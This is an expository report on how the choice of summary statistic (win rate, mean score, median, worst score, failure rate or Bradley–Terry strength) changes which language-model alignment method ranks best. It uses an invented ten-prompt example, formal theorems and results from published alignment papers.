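# How the choice of summary statistic changes which alignment method looks best

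## What the statistics measure, on one small example

An alignment method is a training or prompting procedure meant to make a language model's behaviour more helpful, honest or harmless. Researchers have published dozens of them, many of which are variants of direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, so that answers like the preferred one become more likely. Anyone who proposes a new method has to show that it beats the old ones, usually by putting them all through the same test. Such a test produces hundreds or thousands of judgements on single answers. That is too many to rank the methods by reading them, so researchers reduce the judgements to one number per method, called a summary statistic, such as the share of comparisons the method wins, its average score, or how often it fails badly.

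These statistics can rank the same methods differently even when every calculation is correct. *Better than Average* (Peyrard, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) re-analysed 296 evaluations of systems for translation, summarisation, image captioning and dialogue. The system with the highest mean score differed from the one with the highest median score in 18% of the evaluations. It differed from the top system under the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each system one strength according to how often it outscores the others, in 40%. These percentages may not hold for alignment methods, because the evaluations used automatic scoring formulas and included no aligned chatbots. But the statistics can disagree about alignment methods for the same reason, and ten prompts are enough to show how.

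### How an alignment comparison runs

Peyrard and colleagues break an evaluation into four parts: the systems, a shared test set, a way of scoring each output, and a rule for judging the systems from those scores. In an alignment comparison, the systems are usually copies of one base model, each trained with a different method. Every copy answers the same prompts. AlpacaEval 2, a widely used benchmark, has 805 prompts by default, according to *SP^2DPO* (2026). MT-Bench, also widely used, has 80 multi-turn conversational questions.

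A judge, which can be a person but is now mostly another language model, then reads the answers. It can score them one at a time, as on MT-Bench, where *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes the result as the average rating on a scale from 1 to 10. Or it can compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, sometimes with the option of calling a tie. Language models that judge pairs tend to favour an answer because of where it appears, so careful researchers shuffle the order. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) did this with GPT-5-nano as the judge.

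The number of verdicts needed to compare every pair of models grows quickly as models are added. *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection* (Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) compares 22 models with one another on 750 prompts, which takes 173,250 verdicts per judge. Comparing each model with a single fixed opponent takes about a tenth as many. Most benchmarks therefore use one fixed opponent, called the baseline. In AlpacaEval 2, as *ξ-DPO* (2026) sets it up, GPT-4 Turbo is both the baseline and the judge.

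The evaluation produces a table of scores or verdicts, with a row for each prompt and a column for each method. A summary statistic is a rule for reducing that table to one number per method.

### The formulas

Write N for the number of prompts. If a method wins W of its paired comparisons against some opponent and ties T of them, then

win rate = (W + T/2) / N.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) follows the convention of counting a tie as half a win, as do Don-Yehiya and colleagues. If the judge has to choose a winner, T is zero. The formula uses only the direction of each verdict, so a narrow win counts as much as a large one. A win rate also depends on the opponent, so a figure of 80% can't be interpreted without knowing what the method was compared against.

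For the other statistics each answer needs a score of its own. Call the scores x₁ to x_N. Then

mean = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) / N.

Here the size of every gap matters, which assumes that a step from 1 to 2 on the judge's scale is worth as much as a step from 9 to 10.

A quantile marks a place in the sorted list of a method's scores:

q-quantile = the smallest score s such that at least q × N answers score s or lower.

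The quantile at q = 0.5 is the median, or middle score (for an even number of prompts, people often average the two middle scores). A low quantile describes a method's bad answers, and the lowest score is the limiting case.

Finally, if F answers fall below some threshold, or break some rule,

failure rate = F / N.

Karouzos and colleagues report safety as one minus the share of answers that an automatic moderation tool flags as unsafe. In long conversations or tasks, the timing of a failure also matters. Researchers can show it with a survival curve, which plots the share of runs still free of failure after each turn.

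The mean, the quantiles and the failure rate are each computed from a single method's column, so reordering the column doesn't change them. A win rate compares two columns prompt by prompt, so reordering one of them can change it.

### Ten prompts, three methods

Suppose a judge scores three methods on ten prompts as follows. The numbers are invented.

| Prompts | Method A | Method B | Method C |
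|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| 7 and 8 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| 9 and 10 | 1 | 7 | 10 |

Method A is good and occasionally terrible. B is the same every time. C is mostly mediocre and sometimes superb.

In each paired comparison, the higher score wins. A beats B on the first eight prompts (80%) and C on the first six (60%). B also beats C on the first six (60%). Ranked by win rate, the order is A, B, C.

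The means are 6.6 for A (eight 8s and two 1s make 66), 7.0 for B and 7.6 for C. The order is now C, B, A, the reverse of the previous one, because the mean takes margins into account. A beat B eight times by one point each and lost twice by six points each.

The other statistics add orders of their own:

| Statistic | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 6.6 | 7.0 | 7.6 | C, B, A |
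| Median | 8 | 7 | 6 | A, B, C |
| Worst score | 1 | 7 | 6 | B, C, A |
| 90% quantile | 8 | 7 | 10 | C, A, B |
| Share of answers below 7 | 20% | 0% | 60% | B, A, C |
| Share of answers below 8 | 20% | 100% | 60% | A, C, B |

Three methods can be ranked in six ways, and all six appear in the table. The last two rows both report a failure rate, but raising the failure threshold by one point moves B from best to worst. The choice of threshold can matter as much as the choice of statistic.

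Whether A is the best method or the worst depends on how much two disasters in ten matter, which the scores can't determine. Levtsov and Ustalov (2025), in *Confidence and Stability of Global and Pairwise Scores in NLP Evaluation*, deliberately produced a profile roughly like A's by attaching long random strings to 5% of the outputs of text-generation systems. Under two scores that measure distance from a reference text, the damaged systems dropped to near the bottom, but the ranking from paired comparisons hardly moved. That stability is welcome if the rare disasters are harmless nonsense, but alarming if they are dangerous advice.

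The win rate depends on whether A fails on prompts where C is weak or where C is strong, which statistics computed on each column separately can't show. If A's two 1s fall on prompts 1 and 2, with 8s everywhere else and the other methods' scores unchanged, all the numbers in the second table stay the same. A still beats B on eight prompts, but it now beats C only on prompts 3 to 6, so C wins that pairing 6 to 4.

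The ranking also depends on the baseline. The order A, B, C came from all three pairings, but most published comparisons use only pairings with the baseline. If B is the baseline in the original table, A wins 80%, C wins 40% and B is at 50% by definition, so the order is still A, B, C. With A as the baseline, C wins 40% and B only 20%, so C overtakes B. With C as the baseline, A and B tie at 60%. The baseline matters in real comparisons too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried 22 baselines and found that the choice affected the final ranking about as much as the choice of judge did. Very strong and very weak baselines did worst. OpenAI's o3, one of the very strong ones, beat every other model on roughly 500 of the 750 prompts, and those prompts can't help rank the other models because they all lost.

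### Calling a one-point gap a tie

Many of the wins above were by a single point, and there is some reason to doubt that a judge can tell a 7 from an 8. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two language models scored two sets of answers, and the scores differed on average by 0.19 and 0.36 points out of ten. The same models still picked winners when they had to choose, but on questions with almost no gap in score, they often picked a different winner when asked again.

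If a gap of one point or less counts as a tie, A and B tie on the first eight prompts and B wins the last two, so B beats A. B and C tie on the first six and C wins the other four, so C beats B. Every gap between A and C is at least two points, so A still beats C by 6 to 4.

When ties count as half wins, B beats A with a win rate of 60%, C beats B with 70%, and A beats C with 60%. These results form a cycle, so no ranking fits all three. The cycle doesn't depend on near-draws, since each win rate is at least 60%. Only the tie rule has changed from before, and the scores and their means are the same.

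A researcher who wants a ranking anyway can average each method's win rate over its two opponents. That gives C 55%, A 50% and B 45%. Under the original rule, without ties, the averages are 70% for A and 40% each for B and C. Averaging produces a different winner under each rule, and a reader who sees only the averages can't tell that there was a cycle.

### Statistic, way of asking, noise

In the example, the judge's scores stayed fixed while the statistic changed. Published results seldom isolate the statistic this way. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares twelve methods, including plain fine-tuning on example answers, and reports three numbers for each: the AlpacaEval 2 win rate, a length-controlled win rate (an estimate of the result had both answers been equally long) and the mean MT-Bench score. Of two older methods trained on Llama3-8B, DPO has the higher win rate (17.7%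 against 15.1% for KTO), but KTO has the higher mean score (6.8 against 6.6).

The win rate and mean columns use different prompts, and the judge picked winners for the win rate and gave scores for the mean. Either difference alone could have reversed the ranking of the two methods, so the reversal may not come from the choice of statistic.

In a clearer example from the same results, the method CPO on the model Qwen3-8B ranks second of twelve by raw win rate but seventh by length-controlled win rate. Both rates come from the same verdicts, so the choice of statistic caused the change in rank. However, CPO held second place by only half a percentage point, or about four of the 805 prompts, which could easily be luck.

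So a ranking can change because the researchers computed a different statistic from the same data, asked the judge a different question, or happened to sample different prompts and answers. This report is about the choice of statistic. The other two causes need to be separated from it because all three look the same in a results table.

*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) kept the statistic fixed and changed how people judged the answers. The statistic was the win rate against an older OpenAI model on 553 prompts. Both methods drew 64 answers from a base model and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest. One method's scoring model was trained on ratings of single answers, and the other's on choices between pairs. When people chose between two answers, the choice-trained method gained 11.2 points over the base model and the ratings-trained method gained 5.3.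 When people rated answers one by one, the choice-trained method gained 4.3 points and the ratings-trained method gained 5.

Each method did best under the kind of question it had learned from, but the second method's lead was only 0.7 points. With 553 prompts, a win rate near 40% has a standard error of about two points, so that lead is too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a six-point advantage disappeared when the question changed.

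Bansal and colleagues also found that ratings and choices disagreed on nearly 60% of pairs. Among human annotators, the two contradicted each other outright on only about 14% of pairs. On the other 45% or so, one method gave a tie and the other a winner. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in four language-model judges. When two answers followed their formatting instructions equally well, the judges gave them identical scores 85% to 93% of the time, but called a tie only 2% to 7% of the time when comparing them directly. A study that compares a win rate with a mean score is therefore comparing two sets of judgements, even if it uses the same prompts and the same judge throughout, as *Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) does on MT-Bench. Isolating the effect of the statistic requires computing both from one set of judgements, as in the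 ten-prompt example.

Noise is the more familiar worry. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits it into the part that comes from which questions the researchers drew and the part that comes from a model answering the same question differently each time. If one model gets 50 of 100 questions right and another gets 52, the difference is nothing, because a fresh draw of questions would typically shift either count by about 5. Comparing the models question by question helps, since

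variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B,

and models tend to find the same questions hard, which makes the covariance positive. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends such question-level differences for the same reason.

Even with pairing, Don-Yehiya and colleagues calculate that it takes 617 decisive comparisons to detect reliably that one method wins 55% of them. That requires well over a thousand prompts, because some prompts don't separate the two methods. Many published leads may not meet this standard. In *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, Li (2026) trained twenty versions of DPO five times each and tested them on school mathematics, where answers are either right or wrong. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant significantly beat the plain version, including the best one, which led by 4.1 points.

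The draw of questions counts as noise if the claim is about the wider population of questions, but not if it is only about the fixed set used in the test. *New Report*, a February 2026 statement from the US standards institute NIST, separates these two kinds of performance and notes that two models can differ significantly on the fixed set but not on the wider population.

Adding more prompts doesn't average out the effect of the choice of judge. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, simulated comparisons that used one judge and one wording of the instructions. At 2,000 comparisons, the 95% intervals contained the average result over several judges and wordings only 78% of the time, because the extra data had narrowed them around the result from one judge and one wording.

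With only ten prompts, the differences in the invented example could easily be noise. C's mean is one point above A's, but the standard error of that difference is about 1.4 points. A beats C on six of the ten prompts, but a fair coin comes up heads at least six times in ten on 38% of tries. If the same pattern held over a thousand prompts, the standard error would fall to about 0.14 points for the difference in means and about 1.5 percentage points for A's 60% win rate. A's win rate over C would then be more than six standard errors above 50%, and C's mean would be more than six standard errors above A's.

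## The case for win rates

In the ten-prompt example, C came first by mean score even though it beat A on only four prompts, because two of those wins were by nine points. Defenders of win rates doubt that such margins should count, since most preference data record only which of two answers won. *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data* (Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues, 2026) points out that these data hold only relative information, because nobody observes a score for a single answer. On this view, a summary should use only the recorded verdicts.

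Zhang and Ranganath (2025) make the most precise case for win rates in *Preference learning made easy*. They set two conditions on how an evaluation should treat preference data and prove that any evaluation that meets both is a form of win rate.

### Two conditions and what follows from them

Each entry in a preference dataset consists of a prompt, two answers and a label for the winner. The researcher chooses the source of the prompts and the models that answer them, and the judge determines the probability that one answer beats the other on that prompt. An evaluation takes a model, a source of prompts, a judge and an opponent, and returns a number. Zhang and Ranganath call the opponent, or baseline, the anchor.

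Their first condition, preference-consistency, applies to the smallest possible test, with one prompt, one answer the model always gives and one the anchor always gives. If the model's answer wins with probability p, the evaluation must equal h(p) for some strictly increasing function h. Without this condition, a model could score highly while giving only the answer the judge likes less.

The other condition, prevalence-consistency, sets how small tests combine into large ones. If a model gives a good answer 90% of the time and a bad one 10% of the time, its result must be 0.9 times the result for the good answer plus 0.1 times the result for the bad one. The same rule applies to mixtures of prompts and mixtures of anchor answers. An evaluation that breaks this rule weights answers by something other than how often the model gives them.

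The proof takes only a few lines. Any test is a mixture of tests with one prompt and one answer on each side. Prevalence-consistency fixes the weight of each piece and preference-consistency fixes its value, so the whole must be

evaluation = average of h(p),

where p is the probability that the model's answer beats the anchor's, and the average runs over prompts, the model's answers and the anchor's answers. With h(p) = p, this is the ordinary win rate.

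The result excludes some measures that alignment researchers use. One is how often the trained model assigns a higher probability to the preferred answer in a fixed set of answer pairs. *MixDPO* (2026) reports a measure of this type beside its win rates, because a win rate varies with the sampling of answers and with the judge. Using fixed pairs avoids that variation, but the trained model might almost never write the answers in them. Zhang and Ranganath make the same complaint about DPO's training loss. The loss can improve while the win rate falls, if the model gets better at ordering the answers in its dataset but becomes more likely to write bad answers that the dataset doesn't contain. They therefore recommend using the win rate to choose among saved versions of a model.

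The proof depends mostly on prevalence-consistency, the requirement that each answer count in proportion to how common it is. Medians, low quantiles and worst scores all violate it. The median of a mixture, for example, is not generally the weighted average of the medians. The requirement is not neutral, because anyone who wants to weight rare disasters by more than their frequency will reject it, and the theorem is no reason for them to accept it.

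### The choice of h and of anchor

Even if one accepts both conditions, the choice of h can change the ranking. Suppose method P beats the anchor with probability 60% on every prompt, while method Q beats it with probability 99% on half the prompts and 15% on the other half. Their ordinary win rates are 60% and 57%, so P leads. If h is instead the logit, the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), P averages 0.41 and Q averages 1.43, so Q leads. The logit stretches the scale near 0 and 1, so a step from 98% to 99% raises the average about as much as a step from 50% to 67%.

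The best argument for the ordinary win rate here is that it can be estimated from one verdict per pair. Each verdict is either a win (1) or a loss (0), and the average of many verdicts estimates the average of p directly. The logit of 0 or 1 is infinite, so estimating a logit win rate requires repeated judgements of the same pair or a model that predicts p. Repeated judgements are rare in training data. *ResponseRank* (2025) notes that large preference datasets typically contain each comparison only once, which makes it hard to infer the strength of a preference from choices. If a judge always gives the same verdict on the same pair of answers, every p is 0 or 1, and any h with finite values ranks the methods in the same order as the ordinary win rate.

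Zhang and Ranganath also trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters using three choices of h in the objective (p itself, its logarithm and its logit). No choice consistently produced the highest win rate. Optimisation success, measured by the training loss, predicted the win rate much better than the choice of h did. The choice therefore matters little for training at present, but these results don't show which h to report.

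The theorem doesn't restrict the anchor either. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO and, separately, with plain fine-tuning on highly rated answers. DPO had the higher raw win rate against GPT-4o, 37.6% to 35.5%, but the lower one against an older version of GPT-4, 54.1% to 63.4%. The lead against GPT-4o is no larger than its standard error and could be chance, but the nine-point deficit against the older model is too large to be chance. Win rates against either anchor satisfy both of Zhang and Ranganath's conditions.

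### The Bradley–Terry model

A win rate describes one pairing. A leaderboard has to combine many pairings, often with gaps where two models never met, and most leaderboards do so with the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each method i a positive strength λᵢ and sets

probability that A beats B = λ_A / (λ_A + λ_B).

The odds that A beats B are λ_A to λ_B, so only ratios of strengths matter, and odds multiply along a chain. Zhang and Ranganath give an example in which A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. The odds are 1.5 and 2.33, and their product is 3.5, so the model requires A to beat C about 77.8% of the time (3.5 / 4.5). This is much stricter than requiring a consistent order, which A would satisfy by beating C 51% of the time.

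The model can also be written in terms of scores r, the logarithms of the strengths. The logit of the probability that A beats B is then r_A − r_B. Leaderboards usually convert these scores to a scale like that of chess ratings. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) explains that a gap of 400 points on this scale means tenfold odds. In the example above, A would score about 218 points higher than C.

To fit the model, a researcher looks for the strengths that make the observed verdicts most probable. Peyrard and colleagues describe a simple procedure. It starts from arbitrary strengths, and at each step every method gets a new one,

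new λᵢ = (wins of i) / (sum of 1 / (λᵢ + λⱼ) over all comparisons of i with an opponent j).

After rescaling, the step repeats until the strengths stop changing. A win over a strong opponent therefore raises a method's strength more than a win over a weak one, whereas a plain win rate counts them equally. *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), a translation benchmark that reports both strengths and win rates, warns that the two rankings can differ slightly for this reason.

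If every method is compared with every other on the same prompts, sorting the methods by fitted strength gives the same order as sorting them by average win rate. *fev-bench* (2025) states this result for forecasting models. The orders match because, at the best fit, each method's predicted number of wins equals its actual number, and the predicted number rises with the method's strength.

In the ten-prompt example, the fit gives A a strength of 7/3 and B and C a strength of 1 each, because A's average win rate is 70% and the others' are both 40%. The model then predicts that A beats each of them 70% of the time and that B and C are even. No strengths could fit the actual results exactly. A's odds over B were 4 (an 80% win rate) and B's over C were 1.5 (60%), so under the model A's odds over C should have been 4 × 1.5 = 6, but they were 1.5.

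A Bradley–Terry model can represent a set of preferences only if each answer can be assigned a number so that the odds between any two answers equal the ratio of their numbers. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) show in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that when preferences don't have this form, the standard fit returns the closest set of probabilities that does, with closeness weighted towards the pairs that appear most often. The fitted strengths therefore depend partly on which pairs were compared and how often.

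The case for win rates doesn't depend on the Bradley–Terry model. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) notes that the win rate against a chosen opponent can be estimated whether or not the model holds. Frauen and colleagues likewise treat a method's average win rate over all opponents as separate from its Bradley–Terry score, and warn that the score can be biased when the model is wrong.

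Zhang and Ranganath's theorem still permits some means. Suppose each answer has a score r and Bradley–Terry holds for answers to the same prompt. The logit of the probability that an answer beats the anchor's is then the difference between their scores, and averaging it gives the method's mean score minus the anchor's. This difference is an h-win rate, with the logit as h, so the theorem permits it. The theorem excludes means of numbers with no fixed relation to the chance of winning, which may well include the marks out of ten that a judge gives to answers one at a time.

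They also prove that if Bradley–Terry holds, every h and every anchor agree on the best possible model, which always gives the highest-scoring answer to each prompt. Real methods fall short of that, and different choices of h or anchor can rank them differently. For example, the ordinary win rate favours P and the logit win rate favours Q, even though their results are compatible with Bradley–Terry. The model fits if P's answers always score 0.41 above the anchor's, while Q's score 4.60 above it on half the prompts and 1.73 below it on the rest.

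### Majorities and medians

When answers do have scores of their own, a win rate amounts to a decision about which feature of the scores to trust. Peyrard and colleagues identify the feature. Let dᵢ be A's score on prompt i minus B's, and suppose there are no ties. A's win rate is the share of prompts on which dᵢ is positive. If that share is above one half, fewer than half of the differences are negative, so the middle one in the sorted list must be positive. The argument also runs backwards, which gives

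A's win rate over B is above ½ exactly when the median of the differences is above 0.

By contrast, A has the higher mean exactly when the mean of the dᵢ is above 0, because the difference between two means equals the mean of the differences. In the ten-prompt example, A's differences from B have a median of +1 but a mean of −0.4.

The median of the differences can also differ from the difference between the medians. Suppose that on five prompts one method scores 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another scores 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Their means and medians are equal, but the second method wins on four of the five prompts, and the median difference is +1 in its favor.

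A few extreme scores have little effect on a median or on which system wins a paired comparison. If a scoring fault had made A lose two prompts by 600 points each instead of 6, A would still beat B on eight prompts. Peyrard and colleagues tested this in 2,880 simulated evaluations of systems whose true strengths they had set. When they shuffled the scores among the systems on up to 2.5% of the test items, the mean recovered the true order less well, while the median and Bradley–Terry stayed accurate. When they mixed several types of items on which the systems' scores followed different patterns, the median also did worse, but Bradley–Terry did not. The simulated outliers were errors by design rather than real disasters, so it was right to disregard them.

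Win rates are also unaffected by the judge's scale. Suppose the judge in the ten-prompt example had reported the square of each score. The better answer to each prompt would still score higher, so no verdict would change, but the means would become 51.4 for A, 49.0 for B and 61.6 for C, and A would overtake B. A defender of means would have to explain why the original scale was the right one. A win rate also counts each prompt equally when the scale differs from prompt to prompt. If a judge scores mathematics answers from 1 to 10 but poems only from 6 to 8, the mathematics prompts will dominate the mean, though nobody chose to give them more weight.

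This robustness makes differences between systems harder to detect. Peyrard and colleagues re-analysed real systems and found a significant difference in 41% of pairs with a paired t-test, which uses mean differences, but in 35% with the sign test, which uses only which system won each item.

### What a verdict leaves out

The main objection to win rates is that they ignore the size of a difference, which is sometimes what matters most. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove a theorem in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that supports this objection. They consider a developer who has preferences over whole models and a dataset that records only which of two answers is better on each prompt. No procedure using only such a dataset, however large, can always pick the developer's most preferred model.

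They illustrate the problem with three prompts. Model A avoids a dangerous medical error on one, and model B has slightly better spelling or style on the other two, so B wins two of the three. If avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is far better. If the error were actually trivial and avoiding it were worth only 0.3, B would be better, by 0.4 to 0.3. The verdicts are the same in both cases, so no calculation from the verdicts can tell the two cases apart.

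Choosing a different h doesn't help, because h acts on the probability of winning, which doesn't measure how important an improvement is. Whitfill and Slocum compare correcting an obvious spelling mistake with correcting dangerous medical advice. Nearly everyone would prefer the corrected answer in both cases, so p is close to 100% for both, and the Bradley–Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large.

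The two theorems are compatible. Zhang and Ranganath ask what an evaluation may use if it has only preference data, and Whitfill and Slocum show that preference data are sometimes not enough to choose a model. The disagreement is over whether to collect something more. Whitfill and Slocum asked five people how much they would pay for the better answer in each of more than 25,000 comparisons, which reportedly took 6% to 10% longer than only choosing. A model trained on the stated amounts predicted amounts it hadn't seen with 56% less squared error than a model trained on choices alone. The model trained on amounts had the advantage of training on the same kind of number it had to predict, and nobody had to pay what they stated. Still, the gain would be hard to explain if the amounts were only noise. Most preference data therefore lack margins because researchers haven't asked for them, and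 asking need not take much longer.

### Adding more of the prompts that matter

Peyrard and colleagues answer a version of this objection. A system that does a little worse than its rival on many easy items and much better on a few hard ones loses by win rate. If that seems wrong, they reply, the test set doesn't represent what the researcher wants to measure, and most of its items should be hard. They find it odd to leave the test set unchanged and hope that a few large margins will move the mean in the right direction.

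This reply has some merit. Before seeing any results, a researcher can decide to give medical questions more weight than spelling, and can publish that decision. In a mean score, by contrast, the implicit weights depend on the margins the judge reports. The reply also fits Zhang and Ranganath's conditions, which leave the choice of prompts to the researcher.

Deciding how many prompts to add is difficult. For B to beat A by win rate in the ten-prompt example, the researcher would need at least nine prompts of the kind that B wins to outnumber the eight that A wins. Copying each prompt in proportion to its margin would always make the win rate agree with the mean about which method is better, since a six-point loss would then count as six one-point losses. But that requires the margins, which the defenders of win rates hoped to do without. The proportions would also depend on which methods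 are compared. A's worst losses are six times as large as its wins against B, and four and a half times as large against C. The researcher could set the weights by judgement instead, but would then have to judge how much each win or loss matters, and the verdicts don't contain that information.

Changing the mix of prompts also can't help when failures aren't tied to a type of prompt. A method might give slightly better answers than its rival 99% of the time and dangerous advice the other 1%, whatever the question. It would win about 99% of comparisons on any mix of easy and hard prompts. Even with a representative test set, the win rate doesn't measure how bad the losing answers are.

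So the reply works where importance is a property of the question and the researcher can recognise it in advance. Peyrard and colleagues go further and argue that anyone who trusts the mean over the win rate must believe that the better system does worse on most items, which they regard as a sign of distrust in the evaluation. That seems reasonable for a test of translation quality, but it isn't for a safety test, because a method can do better than its rival on most prompts and still be more dangerous.

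### How alignment papers of 2026 use win rates

Alignment papers from 2026 often report win rates but mostly don't argue for them. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) briefly justifies having a language model compare answers in pairs on the grounds that alignment is "inherently preference-based". It uses the win rate as its main measure, on 100 prompts from each of three datasets. *MixDPO* relies on earlier evidence that AlpacaEval win rates agree with human judgements. Such evidence doesn't necessarily apply to a new set-up. Tsai and colleagues, who replaced the default judge and baseline, warn that the published correlation with a human-voted leaderboard was established using the defaults.

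The papers also differ in their choice of opponent. *MixDPO* and *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) compare each method with a fine-tuned model that has had no preference training, so their win rates measure what that training added. Haldar, Xing and Song (2026), in *Divergence based Ranked Preference Alignment for LLMs*, use the untrained base model as the opponent. One of their methods has a win rate of 94.8% on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and 55.3% on one with 8 billion. These two rates can't show which trained model is better, because each model was compared with its own base model. Comparing methods on the same base model is sound, because the opponent is the same for all of them. *VC-Soup* (2026) instead compares its method directly with each rival and reports wins, ties and losses, which comes closest to showing which method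 is better.

Safety researchers also use win rates, although the objection about severity matters most in their field. *An Efficient and Modular Framework for Targeted Harm Mitigation in LLMS* (2026) asks a judge whether a corrected answer is better than the original, possibly harmful one, and averages the win rate over six kinds of harm. A narrow improvement on the mildest harm then counts as much as the removal of the most dangerous advice. *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026) partly accounts for the size of each difference. Its judge compares safety-trained models with versions stripped of their safety training on a five-point scale from a tie to "significantly better", and the reported win rate is the average of these grades. A method that wins less often can therefore score higher, because a few decisive wins can outweigh many narrow losses.

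Papers also differ in how they exclude or reclassify verdicts. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) reports a "win-tie rate", which counts a tie as a full success, so two methods that always tied would each score 100%. In *Towards Spec Learning* (2026), the judge returned no readable verdict on about 70% of the pairs in a dataset of psychotherapy conversations, perhaps because it declined to judge sensitive material. The win rate there covers only the other 30%, which may not resemble the full set of prompts, so the paper calls those results suggestive.

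*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) reports both a win rate and an average difference in scores. In each comparison, the judge picks a winner or calls a tie and also scores both texts from 1 to 5. Both statistics come from the same judge calls, so a reader can see whether a method that wins more often also wins by a larger margin.

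## The case for mean scores

A method that gives slightly better answers than its rival 99% of the time, and dangerous advice the other 1%, wins nearly every paired comparison. With Whitfill and Slocum's values of 0.2 for better style and 100 for avoiding a medical error, the average change per answer is

0.99 × 0.2 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.80,

so the method is much worse than its rival. It would be better only if fewer than about one answer in 500 were dangerous.

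Defenders of mean scores think averaging is the right calculation because a model in use answers many prompts. Its total benefit is the number of answers times the average benefit of each.

### Why an average

This argument assumes that benefits add up. Whitfill and Slocum reach the same conclusion from four conditions on a developer's preferences over whole models. The developer must be able to compare any two models, rank models consistently, and not change preference abruptly when a model's behaviour changes very slightly. The fourth condition, independence, is more demanding. A developer who prefers one model to another must still prefer it when the same share of each model's prompts, chosen at random, goes to the same third model instead.

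Preferences satisfy all four conditions exactly when each answer y to each prompt x has a score r(x, y) such that the developer always prefers the model with the higher value of

sum over x and y of (probability that the model answers x with y) × r(x, y).

Dividing the sum by the number of prompts gives a mean score. The proof uses a standard result from economics about choosing between gambles when the state of the world is unknown. Here, prompts are the states and answers are the outcomes.

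Independence resembles prevalence-consistency, Zhang and Ranganath's condition that each answer count in proportion to how common it is. Developers who rank methods by their median or worst answers will reject both conditions. The theorem that uses independence averages the value of an answer, while Zhang and Ranganath's theorem averages a function of the answer's chance of winning.

A companion theorem shows that the scores still represent the same preferences if we multiply them all by the same positive number or add a constant to every score for a prompt, even if the constant differs between prompts. A judge who marks every answer to a mathematics prompt two points too low therefore doesn't change the ranking, because every method loses the same two points. Squaring the scores, or using a narrower range for poems than for mathematics, can change the ranking. The scores must also reflect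 how much each prompt matters, so the gap between a good and a bad answer has to be wider for a medical question than for a spelling question. The theorems prove that suitable scores exist for such a developer, but a judge's marks out of ten may not be those scores.

Whitfill and Slocum also tested whether the size of improvements helps predict which model people prefer. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for people to judge each model as a whole. The same people first chose the better answer to each prompt and stated how much they would pay for it. A version of DPO trained on the stated amounts favoured the preferred model in 90% of 401 cases, against 83% for ordinary DPO. In the 48 cases where the two methods favoured different models, the version trained on amounts was correct 92% of the time and ordinary DPO 33%. (These add up to more than 100% because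 either choice counted as correct when a person was indifferent.) This is fairly direct evidence that size matters to people, though some of them may have chosen a model to match the amounts they had just stated.

The advantage of training on stated amounts barely shows in an unweighted count. The version trained on amounts picked the preferred answer in 51.6% of new pairs, and ordinary DPO in 51.1%, when both were trained on the full set of stated amounts and choices. Weighting each pair by its stated amount widened the gap, to 56.7% against 52.8%. Ordinary DPO did better on pairs that differed mainly in style.

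### Mean reward and the odds of winning

Few evaluations ask people for amounts of money. Some instead have a person or a language model mark answers against a rubric, a written list of criteria with points for each. Others ask a judge for an overall rating, such as the 1 to 10 of MT-Bench. Still others take scores from a reward model, a language model trained to give each answer a number. In the usual training, which *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes, researchers collect people's choices between pairs of answers, then fit the reward model's scores to those choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

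Reward scores therefore come from the same kind of data as win rates, and the Bradley–Terry assumption links the two exactly. Under that assumption, the odds that a method's answer y beats the baseline's answer b are e^r(y) to e^r(b), where r is the reward, so the log-odds equal r(y) − r(b). Averaging over the prompts and over the answers that each model gives yields

average log-odds of winning = method's mean reward − baseline's mean reward.

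The baseline's mean reward is the same for every method, so ranking methods by mean reward gives the same order as ranking them by average log-odds. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) use this identity in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* to analyse reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model for high mean reward with a penalty for drifting from its starting point. They prove that if Bradley–Terry holds, RLHF, DPO and direct training for high average log-odds all have the same best model. Much alignment training therefore already aims at something close to high mean reward.

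Ranking methods by mean score can give a different order from ranking them by win rate, as it did for methods P and Q. Suppose method X beats the baseline with probability 0.99 on 30% of prompts and 0.35 on the rest, while method Y beats it with probability 0.60 on every prompt.

| | Method X | Method Y |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 0.3 × 0.99 + 0.7 × 0.35 = 54.2% | 60% |
| Average log-odds | 0.3 × 4.60 + 0.7 × (−0.62) = 0.95 | 0.41 |

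X has a higher mean reward than Y despite its lower win rate, but that lead depends heavily on X's near-certain wins. If X won 90% of the time instead of 99% on its good prompts, its win rate would fall only to 51.5%, but its average log-odds would fall to 0.23, below Y's. X loses its lead at about 94%, and few evaluations judge the same pair of answers often enough to tell 94% from 99%.

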